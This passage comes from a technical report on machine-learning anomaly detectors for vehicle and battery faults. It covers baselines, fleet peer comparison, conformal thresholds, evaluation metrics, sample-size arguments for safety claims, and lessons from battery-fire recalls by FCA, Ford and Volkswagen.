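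Kotla suggests that the strong resemblance between neighbouring readings is part of the cause. A simpler possible cause, as with the autoencoder on the trucks, is that the calibration errors came from the samples Kotla had used to fit the model, so they were smaller than errors on new data. The cars also changed during the race as they burned fuel and wore their tyres.

A new car has no history from which to calculate a baseline. A worse problem arises if the vehicle is already faulty when the engineer records its baseline. Bus J, one of the Swedish buses, ran with an unusually cool engine from the first day of the study in August 2011. The operator and the manufacturer's engineers couldn't explain it and suspected an error in the data. The difference disappeared that autumn after a workshop replaced an electronic control unit. Liquid had leaked into the unit's connector and caused a short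 circuit that kept the cooling fan running at full speed. A detector calibrated on bus J's first months would have treated the fault as normal and might have raised an alarm after the repair.

### Correcting for operating conditions

A different approach is to predict what a signal should be under the current conditions and score only the difference between the predicted and measured values. DyAD does this for batteries, and Jain and Tarey did it for load-carrying vehicles. Leaving out a condition can create false anomalies. An earlier version of Kotla's slip model did not include the car's speed, so ordinary acceleration out of a corner could look like wheel slip.

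Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, use an autoencoder that distinguishes changes in operating conditions from possible faults. They divide its inputs into control variables, such as settings an operator chooses, and sensor measurements, which show how the machine responds. The model adapts to changes in the control variables, which usually mean a new way of operating, but treats changes in the sensor measurements differently because they may indicate a fault. This method beat other adaptation methods on data from two industrial flow facilities, but Sun and Fink did not test it on vehicles.

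Deciding which signals to treat as operating conditions is difficult. If an engineer gives the model fan speed as a condition, the model predicts bus J's cool engine from the fan running at full speed, and the fault no longer shows in the score. Fan speed can still look like a condition, because the control unit commands it and it strongly affects engine temperature. Outdoor temperature and road gradient are safer choices because a fault in the vehicle cannot change them, although a faulty sensor can misreport them.

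### Comparing a vehicle with its peers

Rögnvaldsson and colleagues found bus J by comparing it with the other buses. Their method, consensus self-organising models, needs no fixed definition of a healthy engine. Each bus summarises a day of coolant temperatures as a histogram and sends only the histogram to a server, which collects up to 133 a week from the 19 buses. To test one bus, the server sets that bus's histograms aside and finds the histogram among the rest with the smallest total distance to the others. For each histogram it set aside, it then calculates what share of the rest lie further from this central one.

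For a healthy bus, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, while for a deviating bus it stays near 0. The server averages the shares over 30 days and calculates the probability that a healthy bus would have an average that low. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues first set the limit at a probability of 10⁻⁵. If the daily values were independent, this would mean less than one false alarm per signal in ten years for the whole fleet.

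The researchers also tested a method that calibrated itself on each bus's first 200 days. It flagged bus after bus in the winter months, apparently because of the cold. The peer comparison showed no such pattern, since the other buses drove in the same weather. The peer comparison flagged 16 of the 19 buses at some point in the four years, and repair records explain at least five of these cases with certainty. In four of those five, the cause was a cooling fan stuck at full speed, a fault for which the manufacturer had written no diagnostic code.

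The method is slow. If 30 independent daily shares average below about 0.275, the probability falls below 10⁻⁵. Even a fault so severe that the bus has a share of 0 every day takes 14 days to pull the average down that far. That delay is acceptable for a cooling fan, but the defective battery cell in the earlier example becomes dangerous after six days.

The calculated probabilities were also much too low. For the comparison, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues relaxed the limit until 10% of the data lay beyond it. That limit corresponded to a probability of about 0.001, so healthy buses should have passed it only about 0.1% of the time. Some of the excess came from real faults, but much of it had other causes. A bus that spent two weeks indoors for a gearbox repair had a warmer engine than the others, and its average could stay low for up to a month afterwards. Accurate records of workshop visits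 would have removed many of these alarms. The method performed poorly on air compressors. Bus J had its compressor replaced twice in 2013 without showing a deviation.

The approach assumes that most of the machines are healthy and that they operate in similar ways and surroundings, as Hendrickx, Meert and colleagues (2019) state in *A general anomaly detection framework for fleet-based condition monitoring of machines*. Where use or surroundings differ, they suggest normalising the data or sorting the machines into comparable groups. City buses suit the approach well. Private cars in different countries need narrower groups, but a group of ten cars gives a weak definition of normal.

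No way of grouping vehicles helps when most of them have the same fault. A batch of badly made cells, or a software error in every car of a model year, shifts the consensus that each vehicle is compared with. The method of Yao and colleagues, which compares each battery cell with the median of its module, has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Otherwise the module is an excellent peer group, because its cells share their age, climate, load and driver.

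### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between one threshold for the whole fleet and a separate one for each vehicle. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) explains that separate models are unreliable for units with little data, while a single model of all the data generalises poorly. *On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions* (2023) describes how partial pooling lets some parameters vary between units but ties them together through a population distribution. This lets the model represent harmless variation within the fleet.

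In the simplest case, the estimate of a vehicle's average healthy score is

estimate = *w* × vehicle's own average + (1 − *w*) × fleet average, where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of the true averages across the fleet, *σ* is the standard deviation of one vehicle's scores, and *n* is the number of independent scores from that vehicle. If *τ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 1, a car with four scores has a *w* of 0.5. If those scores average 0.8 above the fleet average, the estimate is 0.4 above it. With 36 scores, *w* is 0.9, so the estimate depends mostly on the car's own scores.

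Blending the car's own average with the fleet's helps most early on, when the car has few scores. With four scores, the typical error is 0.5 with either average alone and 0.35 with the blend. Scores from overlapping windows are not independent, so it is safer to count drives than scores.

*Inter-turbine Modelling of Wind-Farm Power using Multi-task Learning* (2025) reports that hierarchical models have reduced uncertainty for units with little data in earlier engineering work, and mentions a survival analysis of a truck fleet among their uses. Predicting when trucks fail is a different task from setting an alarm threshold, so the case for partial pooling in detectors is mainly statistical.

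The formula also shows how a fault gets into the baseline. Suppose a car has a defect from new that adds 4 to every score. After four drives its estimate is 2, which leaves an excess of 2 for the detector to pick up. After 36 drives the estimate is 3.6 and the excess is only 0.4. Partial pooling slows this down, and an engineer who stops updating the estimate after a few drives keeps most of that protection.

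### Weighted and adaptive conformal thresholds

Weighted conformal methods count some calibration scores more than others. Suppose an engineer has 900 summer drives and 100 winter drives from healthy cars, and it is now winter. Giving the winter drives a weight of 1 and the summer drives a weight of 0 makes the calibration data match the season. In an example by Hennhöfer and colleagues, weighting brought the share of false alarms among all alarms back to its target after such a shift.

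Weighting the drives reduces the effective sample size. With an effective sample of 100 drives, the strictest target the detector can enforce is about 1%. In practice, the engineer also has to estimate the weights, but the guarantee that Hennhöfer and Preisach set out applies to exact weights.

Kotla (2026), in *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Lab-to-Track Thermal Transfer in EV Motorsport Powertrains*, calibrated an error bound on real data from a lithium-ion cell that followed a city driving cycle at room temperature. The bound covered 95% of the errors under those conditions but only 70.1% on a highway cycle at 45 °C, which weighted conformal prediction raised to only 72.4%. A detector with this bound as its threshold would wrongly flag 30% of healthy readings without the weights and 28% with them, against a target of 5%.

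Kotla tested one cell type, and the temperature changes were calculated from the measured current using a formula with two assumed constants, so the result is only indicative. Still, it illustrates that even when the two datasets overlap, weighting corrects for a different mix of conditions but not for a battery that responds differently to the same conditions.

Adaptive versions update the weights in service. In *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, an IBM study, Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) learn weights that make past p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should for healthy data. They guarantee that the false-alarm probability is at most the target *α* plus a drift term. The drift term is the weighted average of how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the new score swapped places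 with each old one. If that change is 0.02 for old scores carrying half of the weight and zero for the rest, the drift term is 0.01. This hardly matters for a target of 5%, but for a target of 10⁻⁴ it raises the bound to 101 times the target.

Giving old scores less weight shrinks the drift term but raises the lowest rate the detector can enforce, which is 1 divided by the sum of the weights plus 1. If each score counts 0.99 times as much as the next newer one, the weights add up to about 100 and the floor is about 1%. Lowering the floor to 10⁻⁴ requires a factor of about 0.9999 and a memory of about 10,000 scores. At two drives a day and one score per drive, collecting that many takes nearly 14 years, longer than many cars stay with one owner.

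### When recalibration learns the fault

Any baseline that updates in service can adapt to a fault that grows slowly enough. Sun and Fink warn that adapting to unlabelled data can make a model treat faulty readings as normal. Conformal methods have the same problem. If 1% of the past scores came from an undetected fault and were the highest recorded, a detector with a target false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ misses about 99% of new scores from that fault.

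How much of a fault a baseline absorbs depends on the baseline's memory and the speed of the fault. Suppose the detector computes one score a night and raises an alarm if the score is more than 3.72 above its baseline. Each night it also moves the baseline one thirtieth of the way towards the latest score. A failing coolant pump adds 0.02 to the score each day. The baseline rises with the score and settles 0.6 behind it, so the chance of an alarm stays at 9 × 10⁻⁴ a night. After 250 days the pump has added 5 to the score, but the chance that the detector has raised any alarm is only about one in five. With a fixed baseline, the chance of an alarm on a given night would reach 50% by day 186 and 90% by day 250.

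The same baseline absorbs little of a fast fault. If a battery defect adds 4 to the score over six days, the baseline absorbs only about 0.3 of that increase. The danger is therefore from faults that develop over a longer period than the baseline's memory, and a memory of 30 days is too short for a part that wears out over a year.

The obvious protection is a frozen reference, a baseline recorded when the vehicle was known to be healthy and never updated automatically. Calibration drift then becomes visible. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which describes an attack detector, presents the gradual increase in alarms when normal behaviour shifts as an advantage of a fixed threshold. That detector's score emphasises sudden rises and is less sensitive to slow shifts, which reduces false alarms from drift. In a vehicle, such a score would also tend to miss a slow fault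 like the coolant pump's.

A frozen reference produces more and more false alarms as a healthy vehicle ages. A reasonable compromise is a capped adjustment that lets the baseline follow recent scores up to a fixed distance from the frozen reference. With a cap of 0.5, the adjustment can hide 0.5 of the coolant pump's effect, and the alarm comes about 25 days later than with no adjustment. In the worst case, the baseline has risen by 0.5 and the vehicle's healthy scores have since returned to their old level. The chance of catching a fault that adds 4 then falls from 61% to 41%, the same loss as for the low-scoring car. If healthy ageing raises the scores by 1, the cap corrects half of it and the false-alarm probability rises to 6.4 × 10⁻⁴. An engineer can choose the cap by comparing these effects for the smallest fault that has to be caught.

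When the baseline reaches its cap, the software can request an inspection. If the mechanic finds nothing wrong, the engineer can record a new reference. The engineer should also record one after a repair or a software update, since the old reference no longer describes the vehicle.

Data from the rest of the fleet can make the cap tighter. Winter shifts the scores of every bus in a city, but a failing pump shifts the scores of only one. The baseline can therefore follow the fleet's median over a wide range, and a single vehicle's departure from that median over only a narrow one. A defect shared by the whole fleet would still move the median, so the median needs its own cap, measured from a reference frozen when the model was new.

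Free adaptation on the vehicle also conflicts with TR 5469's limits on learning in service. An adjustment is easier to defend if engineers fixed and tested its limits before release, and somebody has to approve each new reference beyond the adjustment's limits.

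## Measuring how many faults the detector misses

A team can measure false alarms on any healthy car, but missed faults only on faulty cars, which are rare. Before the first test run, the team should decide which faults count, where to get examples of them, which vehicles to keep out of development and how early an alarm has to come.

### Finding faults to test on

The list of fault types follows from the hazard analysis. For each type, the team records how it appears in the signals, how long it takes to become dangerous and what share of all dangerous faults it accounts for. Diagnostic coverage depends on this share, which is usually the hardest of the three to find.

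Faults from the field are the most realistic, but they are a biased sample. If the team opens only the battery packs that its detector flagged, it will never find the defects the detector missed. Opening unflagged packs at random would avoid this bias but would be too expensive. If one pack in 2,000 is defective and the detector catches half of those, the team would have to open about 4,000 unflagged packs, on average, to find one missed defect. Faults found some other way, such as through a driver's complaint or a routine inspection, are the useful ones, so the team should log how it learned of each fault.

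On a test bench, engineers deliberately create faults in real hardware. For example, connecting a 2,000-ohm resistor across one cell of a healthy pack drains the cell like a small internal short circuit. The engineer knows to the second when the fault began, which is usually missing from field data. But the resistor sits outside the cell, so it doesn't heat the cell from within, and the fault doesn't get worse unless somebody swaps the resistor for one with lower resistance.

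Injection alters recorded data in software. It can easily produce thousands of faults, so evaluators may be tempted to use them in place of the other two.

### What injected faults can show

Fault injection is good for finding the smallest fault a detector can catch. An engineer can add a temperature rise of 1, 2, 3 degrees and so on to the data from 100 healthy drives and note the rise at which the detector catches 90% of the faults. If that is 6 degrees, the engineer then needs to find out whether a failing coolant pump raises the temperature by 6 degrees before the engine overheats. The same experiment shows how detection changes with speed, load and weather.

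A detector that misses a clean injected fault will probably miss a noisy real one of the same size. Catching the injected fault is weaker evidence that it would catch the real one. When software lowers the brake torque in a recording, the recorded car still slows down as it originally did, whereas in a real car the driver would press harder and the control units would respond. An injected fault can therefore break relationships between signals that a real fault would leave intact, and a detector may find it for that reason. Özer and colleagues reduce this problem by altering correlated signals together and drawing the size and length of each fault from a range calibrated for its type. Hojjati and colleagues argue that injected faults still lack the variability, noise and context of real ones.

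Fault injection also does not measure how common each fault is. Simulating a thousand short circuits does not show what share of dangerous battery faults are short circuits, so injection alone cannot establish coverage. Engineers also cannot inject a fault that nobody has thought of. A partial remedy is to withhold a whole fault type from the developers and use it only in the final test. The result gives some idea of how the detector handles faults its developers did not foresee, but it is still limited to a type that someone thought to test.

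### Keeping the test separate from development

All data from one vehicle should go either to development or to the test. Overlapping time windows share most of their readings, so splitting by window would put nearly identical data on both sides. Even if the windows don't overlap, as in *EngineAD*, splitting by window would not test the detector on unfamiliar vehicles.

If the detector will calibrate itself on each customer's car in service, the test should let it calibrate on each test vehicle too, using only data from that vehicle's first healthy weeks.

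The team must also fix the threshold before it looks at the test results. Published work often breaks this rule. *LEAP* (2026), for instance, follows a benchmark that computes its standard F1 at the threshold that works best on the labelled data. *RATFM* (2025) sets the threshold at the mean test score plus three standard deviations. This needs no labels, but the threshold still depends on how many faults the test contains.

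Suppose healthy scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and faulty scores are 5 higher. Calculated from healthy data alone, the three-standard-deviation rule gives a threshold of 3, which 98% of faulty scores exceed. If the threshold is instead calculated from test data that are 9% faulty, the faults raise both the mean and the standard deviation, and the rule gives 5.7, which only 25% of faulty scores exceed. Nobody knows the share of faults in service in advance, so neither the threshold nor the detection rate from such a test would carry over.

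The frozen version should include the model, the threshold, and any persistence or recalibration rules. If the team changes any of these after seeing a miss, the test cars become part of the development data, and the next test needs new cars.

### One verdict per fault

For safety, a detector has to raise the alarm early enough to act on. For example, two defective cells might each become dangerous on day 6 and stay in the car until day 20, while the detector gives one result a day.

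| Days with an alarm | Share of faulty days flagged | Warning before day 6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 only | 5% | 3 days | Caught, if the car acts on the first alarm |
| Days 8 to 20 | 65% | None | Missed |

Recall counted by day is higher for the second detector result, even though that result would not have prevented the fire. The team should instead count each fault once and check whether the first alarm left enough time to react before the deadline from the hazard analysis. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a similar research metric, which counts a fault as detected only if the detector flags it within the fault's first *k* time steps. A safety team would choose a different *k* for each fault type.

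When detection is scored by event, a long fault gives even a useless detector many chances to raise an alarm by luck. If alarms arrive at random at 0.46 a day, the rate of battery episodes in the Puttero study, a detector with no skill would be credited with catching 94% of six-day faults. At one false alarm in ten years, it would be credited with under 0.2%. The team therefore has to report the false-alarm rate on healthy test vehicles from the same run, at the same threshold, and subtract the detections expected from chance alone.

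### How point-adjusted F1 rewards random alarms

Much of the research literature uses point-adjusted F1, which has a severe form of this weakness. If any reading in a faulty stretch is flagged, this score treats the whole stretch as flagged, then computes precision, recall and F1. The reasoning, according to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), is that one alert may be enough for a timely reaction. In an example from that study, the adjustment raises the F1 of the same alarms from 0.32 to 0.85.

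One alert may be enough, but the adjustment also inflates precision. Suppose 5% of readings are faulty, in stretches of 100, and a detector flags 2% of all readings at random.

- Its chance of hitting a given stretch is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, so the adjusted recall is 0.87.
- Correctly flagged readings become 0.05 × 0.87, or 4.3% of the data, and false ones are 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9%. The adjusted precision is 0.70.
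- The adjusted F1 is 0.77. Without the adjustment it is 0.03.

At ten readings a second, this detector would raise a false alarm about every five seconds.

The same happens on real benchmarks. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), random scores reached a point-adjusted F1 between 0.80 and 0.97, but an ordinary F1 between 0.08 and 0.23. Many published detectors had done no better than these random scores.

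This affects STREAM-VAE's F1 scores on the vehicle data, 0.794 at the fixed threshold and 0.857 at the best one, because both are point-adjusted. Özer and colleagues give neither the length of the injected faults nor the score of a random detector. If each fault lasted 50 records, flagging 4% of records at random would score about 0.76. If each lasted 20, random flagging at the best rate would score about 0.62. Their results suggest the effect is large, because Anomaly Transformer has an AUC-PR of 0.132, hardly better than the 0.09 of random scores, but a point-adjusted F1 of 0.698 at the best threshold. STREAM-VAE's AUC-PR of 0.532 shows that it does find injected faults, but the 0.794 is a poor guide to how many.

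### The metrics that replaced it

One repair is to combine recall per fault with ordinary precision per reading. *Entropy Causal Graphs for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives the formula:

composite F1 = 2 × *P* × *R*ₑ / (*P* + *R*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of flagged readings that are faulty, and *R*ₑ is the share of faults with at least one flagged reading. The random detector above has a *P* of 0.05 and an *R*ₑ of 0.87, so its score drops from 0.77 to 0.09. *Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends this score when one warning during the fault is enough. Another fix, PA%K, adjusts a stretch only if the detector flagged at least K% of it.

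A third option is VUS-PR, the recommended measure in TSB-AD, a benchmark of more than 1,000 curated time series. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that ordinary AUC-PR scores each reading separately, so an alarm just before a fault's labelled start counts as wrong even though it points to the same fault. VUS-PR puts a buffer around each fault, gives partial credit to alarms inside it, and averages the AUC-PR over many buffer widths. It is slow to compute, taking 7 hours and 38 minutes for 32 detectors on 870 of the benchmark's series.

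Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether detectors with no skill could score well on the replacement metrics. The main test used 250 recordings with one anomaly each, and the fake detectors' outputs included random numbers, random walks and isolated spikes. A metric failed on a recording if a fake detector reached 90% of the best score among six real ones. Lyu also varied the number of fake attempts from which the best was chosen.

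| Metric | Fooled, one attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (closeness of alarms to faults in time) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K at 50% | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

With a single attempt, all four metrics hold up fairly well, but picking the best of several attempts makes the first two unreliable. A random score has an area under the ROC curve of about 0.5 on average. With only one anomaly in the recording, though, that area varies widely between attempts, and the best of many can be high. The AUC-PR of a random score stays close to the share of anomalous readings, a median of 0.34% in these recordings, so picking the best attempt raises it little.

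A team that trains a network with ten random seeds and reports only the best result gains in the same way. An assessor should therefore ask for the results of every run, including those the team discarded.

*LEAP*, published in October 2026, uses VUS-PR as its main measure but still reports the older point-adjusted F1 so that readers can compare its results with the benchmark. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) sorts more than twenty metrics by the problem each one addresses. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* attributes the continuing uncertainty about which detectors work best to flawed evaluation.

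VUS-PR is a sensible way to rank detectors in research, but it isn't suitable evidence for a safety claim. According to *LEAP*, the metric's buffer depends on the signal's dominant period and can reach 600 readings, which is 60 seconds at ten readings a second. An alarm many seconds after a steering fault could therefore still raise the score. The score is also averaged over all thresholds, while the car will use only one.

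### A recall figure that looks like a ceiling

Özer and colleagues also report what they describe as recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, which seems much closer to what a safety team needs. For STREAM-VAE, it is 0.110. If that description is accurate and the rates apply to the whole dataset, the detector finds 393 of the 3,574 faulty records and wrongly flags 364 of the 36,426 healthy ones.

The figure may instead come from flagging the 1% of all records with the highest scores. Those 400 flags could cover at most 11.2% of the faulty records. In that case, STREAM-VAE's 400 flags included about 393 faulty records and seven healthy ones.

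Three details favour this second reading. TFT-Residual, a forecasting detector with a quite different design, also scores 0.110. Both models' scores have a spread of 0.000 over five training runs, although STREAM-VAE's AUC-PR varies by 0.030 over its five. Scores cluster like this when several models reach the same ceiling, and that ceiling would be 0.110 if 9.1% of the records in the test portion were faulty instead of 8.94%.

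The other published figures also fit badly with the first reading. With 393 correct flags and 364 false ones, precision would already be down to 52% when the detector had found only a ninth of the faulty records. If precision did not recover, the AUC-PR could reach 0.532 only if precision stayed near 50% until the detector had found about 90% of them. The area under the ROC curve would then be about 0.9 or higher, but Özer and colleagues report 0.755.

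This is an inference from published tables, and only the raw counts could confirm it. If it is right, the recall at a real 1% false-positive rate is higher than 0.110 but has not been published. The reported number would also not separate good detectors from excellent ones, because their scores would all be capped at the same value. A safety team can avoid the ambiguity by publishing the number of faults caught in time, faults missed, healthy hours and false alarms for each test.

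### How many faults a claim needs

Suppose a detector catches all 29 faults in a test. If its true detection rate were 90%, it would manage this only 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, of the time. The team can therefore claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 faults the probability would be 5.2%, just too high. In general, a test without misses needs *n* faults, where

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(claimed detection rate)

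Each miss the test allows increases the number of independent faults it needs. The table gives that number at 95% confidence for the three coverage classes in ISO 26262.

| Claimed detection rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The published battery datasets are small compared with these numbers. Li and colleagues had 23 cars with an internal short circuit, so detecting every one would support a claim of only an 88% detection rate or better. Detecting all 55 faulty cars in the DyAD data would support 95%. Detecting all 236 faulty passenger cars that Masse counted in public datasets would support 98.7% if they all had the same defect.

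A detector also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One that catches 99.5% of faults has a 22% chance of catching all 299, and one that catches 99.9% has a 74% chance. A team that expects an occasional miss should plan to test with 473 faults from the start.

The team should not start with 299 faults and extend the test to 473 after a miss. A detector that catches exactly 99% of faults would pass that two-stage test 7.6% of the time, so the confidence falls below 95%. Some statistical designs allow checks partway through, but the team must choose one before testing.

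The numbers also apply to each fault type separately. If a detector catches all 299 faults in a test, 290 of a common type and nine of a rare type, the nine support a detection rate of only 72% for the rare type. If that type makes up 30% of dangerous faults on the road, the test supports an overall coverage of about 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.72, or 91%.

### Several faults from one vehicle

The table assumes that the detector's chance of catching a fault doesn't depend on whether it caught the others. This assumption fails for faults from the same vehicle because they share its sensors, climate, driver and baseline. If a car's anomaly scores are generally low, the detector may miss every fault in that car.

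Survey statisticians correct for correlation within groups using the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of faults per vehicle and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. If 300 faults come from 30 vehicles, ten from each, and *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the faults carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. If the detector misses none of them, they support a claimed detection rate of about 95%, whereas 300 independent faults would support 99%.

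| Correlation within a vehicle | Effective number of faults | Claim supported with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 95% |
| 1 | 30 | 90% |

The correction is approximate for detection rates this close to 100%. It also needs a value for *ρ*, which can't be estimated from a test without misses because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is to count vehicles instead of faults, as in the last row. At a correlation of 0.5, reaching 99% would take 165 vehicles with ten faults each (about 1,650 faults), or 299 vehicles with one fault each.

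Injected faults need the same treatment. Ten thousand faults injected into recordings from five test cars tell the team about five cars.

### Service hours as evidence

ISO 26262 offers a way to use field experience directly. Under the proven-in-use argument, in Part 8 of the standard, a manufacturer can show that an existing component is safe from its record on the road instead of from its development process. The required service time is

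hours = (1 / permitted incident rate) × *χ*² / 2

where *χ*² comes from the chi-squared distribution with 2*f* + 2 degrees of freedom at the chosen confidence, and *f* is the number of incidents. An incident is an event that the component caused and that could have violated a safety goal. ISO 26262 asks for 70% confidence. With no incidents, the last factor is −ln(0.3), or 1.204.

| ASIL | Permitted incidents per hour | Hours with no incident | Hours with one incident | Car-years with no incident, at 400 hours a year |
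|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 24 million | 30,000 |
| B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 244 million | 300,000 |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 2.4 billion | 3 million |

The rates and hours without incidents agree with those in Schlummer (2012), a German doctoral thesis on proven-in-use arguments in the car industry, which takes them from the draft of the first edition. For the 2018 edition, Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* derives the same 12 million hours for a rate of 10⁻⁷. ISO has listed Part 8 for revision since July 2024, so the figures may change.

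Schlummer finds it odd that the standard speaks of a lower confidence limit when the formula gives an upper limit on the incident rate. The wording is compatible with the formula if the lower limit refers to the mean time between incidents, which is how Analog Devices reads it.

A confidence level of 70% is lenient. At 95%, the factor is 3.0, and ASIL D would take 3 billion hours. If dangerous faults occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, 120 million hours contain about 12 of them. If no incidents occurred in that time, the record would support a detection rate of 90% at 70% confidence, but only 75% at 95% confidence. Supporting 90% at 95% confidence takes 300 million hours and about 30 faults, close to the 29 in the test without misses. Billions of hours on the road are strong evidence mainly when they contain many faults, and a detector for a rare fault may encounter very few.

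A learned detector would also struggle to accumulate enough operating hours, because a change to it can restart the count. Schlummer explains that a change to calibration data counts as a change to the component if it affects behaviour that could violate a safety goal. A new threshold clearly can affect such behaviour. A fleet of one million cars collects 100 million hours in three months, so a manufacturer that adjusted the threshold every quarter would never reach even the ASIL B figure, unless it could show that the adjustments had no effect on safety.

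The formula also assumes a constant incident rate. Schlummer criticises this assumption for electronics, many of which fail more often when new, and wants the real pattern taken from field data. For a detector, the rate may instead rise later, when ageing shifts the scores, and three million car-years from a fleet of new cars would not cover that period.

Analog Devices warns that field reports leave out minor failures and that redundancy elsewhere in the system can hide others. For example, if the learned detector misses a fault but a temperature limit then disconnects the battery and prevents a fire, the miss goes unrecorded. To count these misses, the manufacturer has to check the data from every confirmed fault, including the harmless ones, to see whether the detector raised an alarm before the deadline.

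## Learning from recalls in which software was meant to detect battery faults

Carmakers rarely publish which faults their detectors miss. Recalls are the main exception, because US law requires carmakers to report safety defects to NHTSA. Several carmakers have responded to battery fires by installing software that looks for failing cells, then replacing only the batteries it flags. Some vehicles caught fire after receiving the software.

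None of these carmakers states in its filings whether engineers trained the software on data to model a healthy battery or set the limits by hand, so the recalls are not evidence for or against machine learning. They show what can happen when the safety remedy is an anomaly detector of any kind. A learned detector that reads the same voltages and temperatures would face most of the same problems.

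### Jeep's three recalls

FCA US, which makes Jeeps, recalled some Wrangler plug-in hybrids in 2023 (NHTSA recall 23V-787) and installed software to detect abnormal batteries. In June and July 2024 it received reports of three fires in Wranglers that already had the software. It also learned of fires in vehicles that the recall had left out. FCA concluded that the software was "ineffective at detecting certain abnormalities", according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V720* (2025) that it filed with NHTSA.

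The second recall, 24V-720, covered 154,032 Wranglers and Grand Cherokees. From December 2024, dealers installed revised software and replaced the battery if needed. By 13 October 2025, FCA knew of nine fires in vehicles with the revised software, and of ten more in vehicles whose cells were made outside the production range the recall covered. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V741* (2025), FCA again calls its remedy ineffective, in almost the same words it used in the form that opened the second recall.

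The cell supplier, Samsung SDI, attributed the fires to damage in the separator, the thin film that keeps a cell's two electrodes apart, combined with "other complex interactions" inside the cell. It had not identified those interactions.

The third recall, 25V-741, covers 320,068 vehicles, every plug-in hybrid of the two models built up to the dates in 2025 when FCA stopped using the suspect batteries. FCA raised its estimate of the share with the defect from 1% to 5%, or from about 1,500 vehicles to about 16,000. The remedy is again a software update, followed by a new battery if needed. FCA added a warranty without time or mileage limits for owners whose vehicles display a related message. FCA does not explain how the third version of the software improves on the second. It filed the report in the week it began mailing the final owner letters, too early to include any results.

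Until a dealer has done the work, FCA asks owners not to charge the battery and to park away from buildings and other vehicles. These are the safeguards someone would have to restore if the detector were removed. Owners with the second version had good reason to think they could charge overnight in a garage again.

### Ford's plug-in hybrids

Ford's first software remedy, 24V-954, came in December 2024 and covered the Lincoln Corsair and the Escape, including its European version, the Kuga. The battery's control unit monitored the cells for anomalies that suggest separator damage. If it detected one, it notified the driver and stopped charging, so the protection didn't depend on the driver's response.

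By 5 November 2025, Ford knew of seven Kugas in Europe whose batteries had vented with the detection software installed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V789* (2025). Venting is the release of hot gas from an overheated cell, and it can start a fire. Ford's engineers recovered parts from five of these cars, but heat had damaged the cells too badly to show a cause. Control-unit data were available for only two cars. Before the venting, those data showed no anomaly that would have triggered the software.

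This is the most informative finding in any of the filings. It rules out the possibility that the software raised an alarm in those two cars but stopping the charge was not enough. It is also evidence against a malfunction. The software seems to have worked as designed on data it classified as acceptable, which is the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

Ford recalled 20,558 US vehicles again in November 2025 without a remedy. It asked owners to limit the charge and drive only in a mode called Auto EV, and scheduled letters about the charge limit for 1 December 2025. It approved new software in July 2026 and planned to mail letters about it by early September, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V091* (2026). Owners therefore had to rely on the charge limit for about nine months.

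The new software updates the control units for the battery and the hybrid drive. It is meant to make short circuits less likely, to detect cell anomalies that may lead to them, and to limit venting if one occurs anyway. The first function could help a car whose battery looks healthy, which the old software could not do. The third starts only once a short circuit exists, so it probably has far less time to act than the second. Ford has not published results for any of the three functions.

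Ford's filings list loss of power as a crash risk, alongside the risk of fire. If a cell short-circuits while the car is moving, the car shuts down its drive system and displays "Stop Safely Now".

### Volkswagen and Porsche

Volkswagen used fault-detection software for the cars in which it could not tell which batteries were bad. In June 2025 its supplier, SK Battery America, CT-scanned cell modules from three ID.4 fires and found no cause. In late September it took apart other damaged modules and found electrodes that had shifted out of position. Its engineers then recognised the same shift in the June scans.

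Once the supplier could list the modules with shifted electrodes, Volkswagen recalled the cars that contained them to replace the modules. It had no clear cause for fires in other cars. However, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V030* (2026), data from three cars that failed in May, June and October 2025 indicate that Volkswagen's Self-Discharge Detection software would have detected a problem in advance. Data from other incidents were inconclusive. In January 2026 Volkswagen recalled all 43,881 US ID.4s that lacked the software, to check their batteries and install it.

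Running a detector on recordings from before a known failure is a good test because it uses real faults and shows how early the alarm would have come. But three detections out of three show only that the detection rate is at least 37%, at 95% confidence, by the sample-size rule for tests without misses. Volkswagen doesn't report how many healthy cars the software would have flagged, or whether its engineers had seen these three failures when they set the software's limits. Volkswagen's *Safety Recall Code* (2026), the instructions to dealers, describes the expected need for replacement modules as "extremely low".

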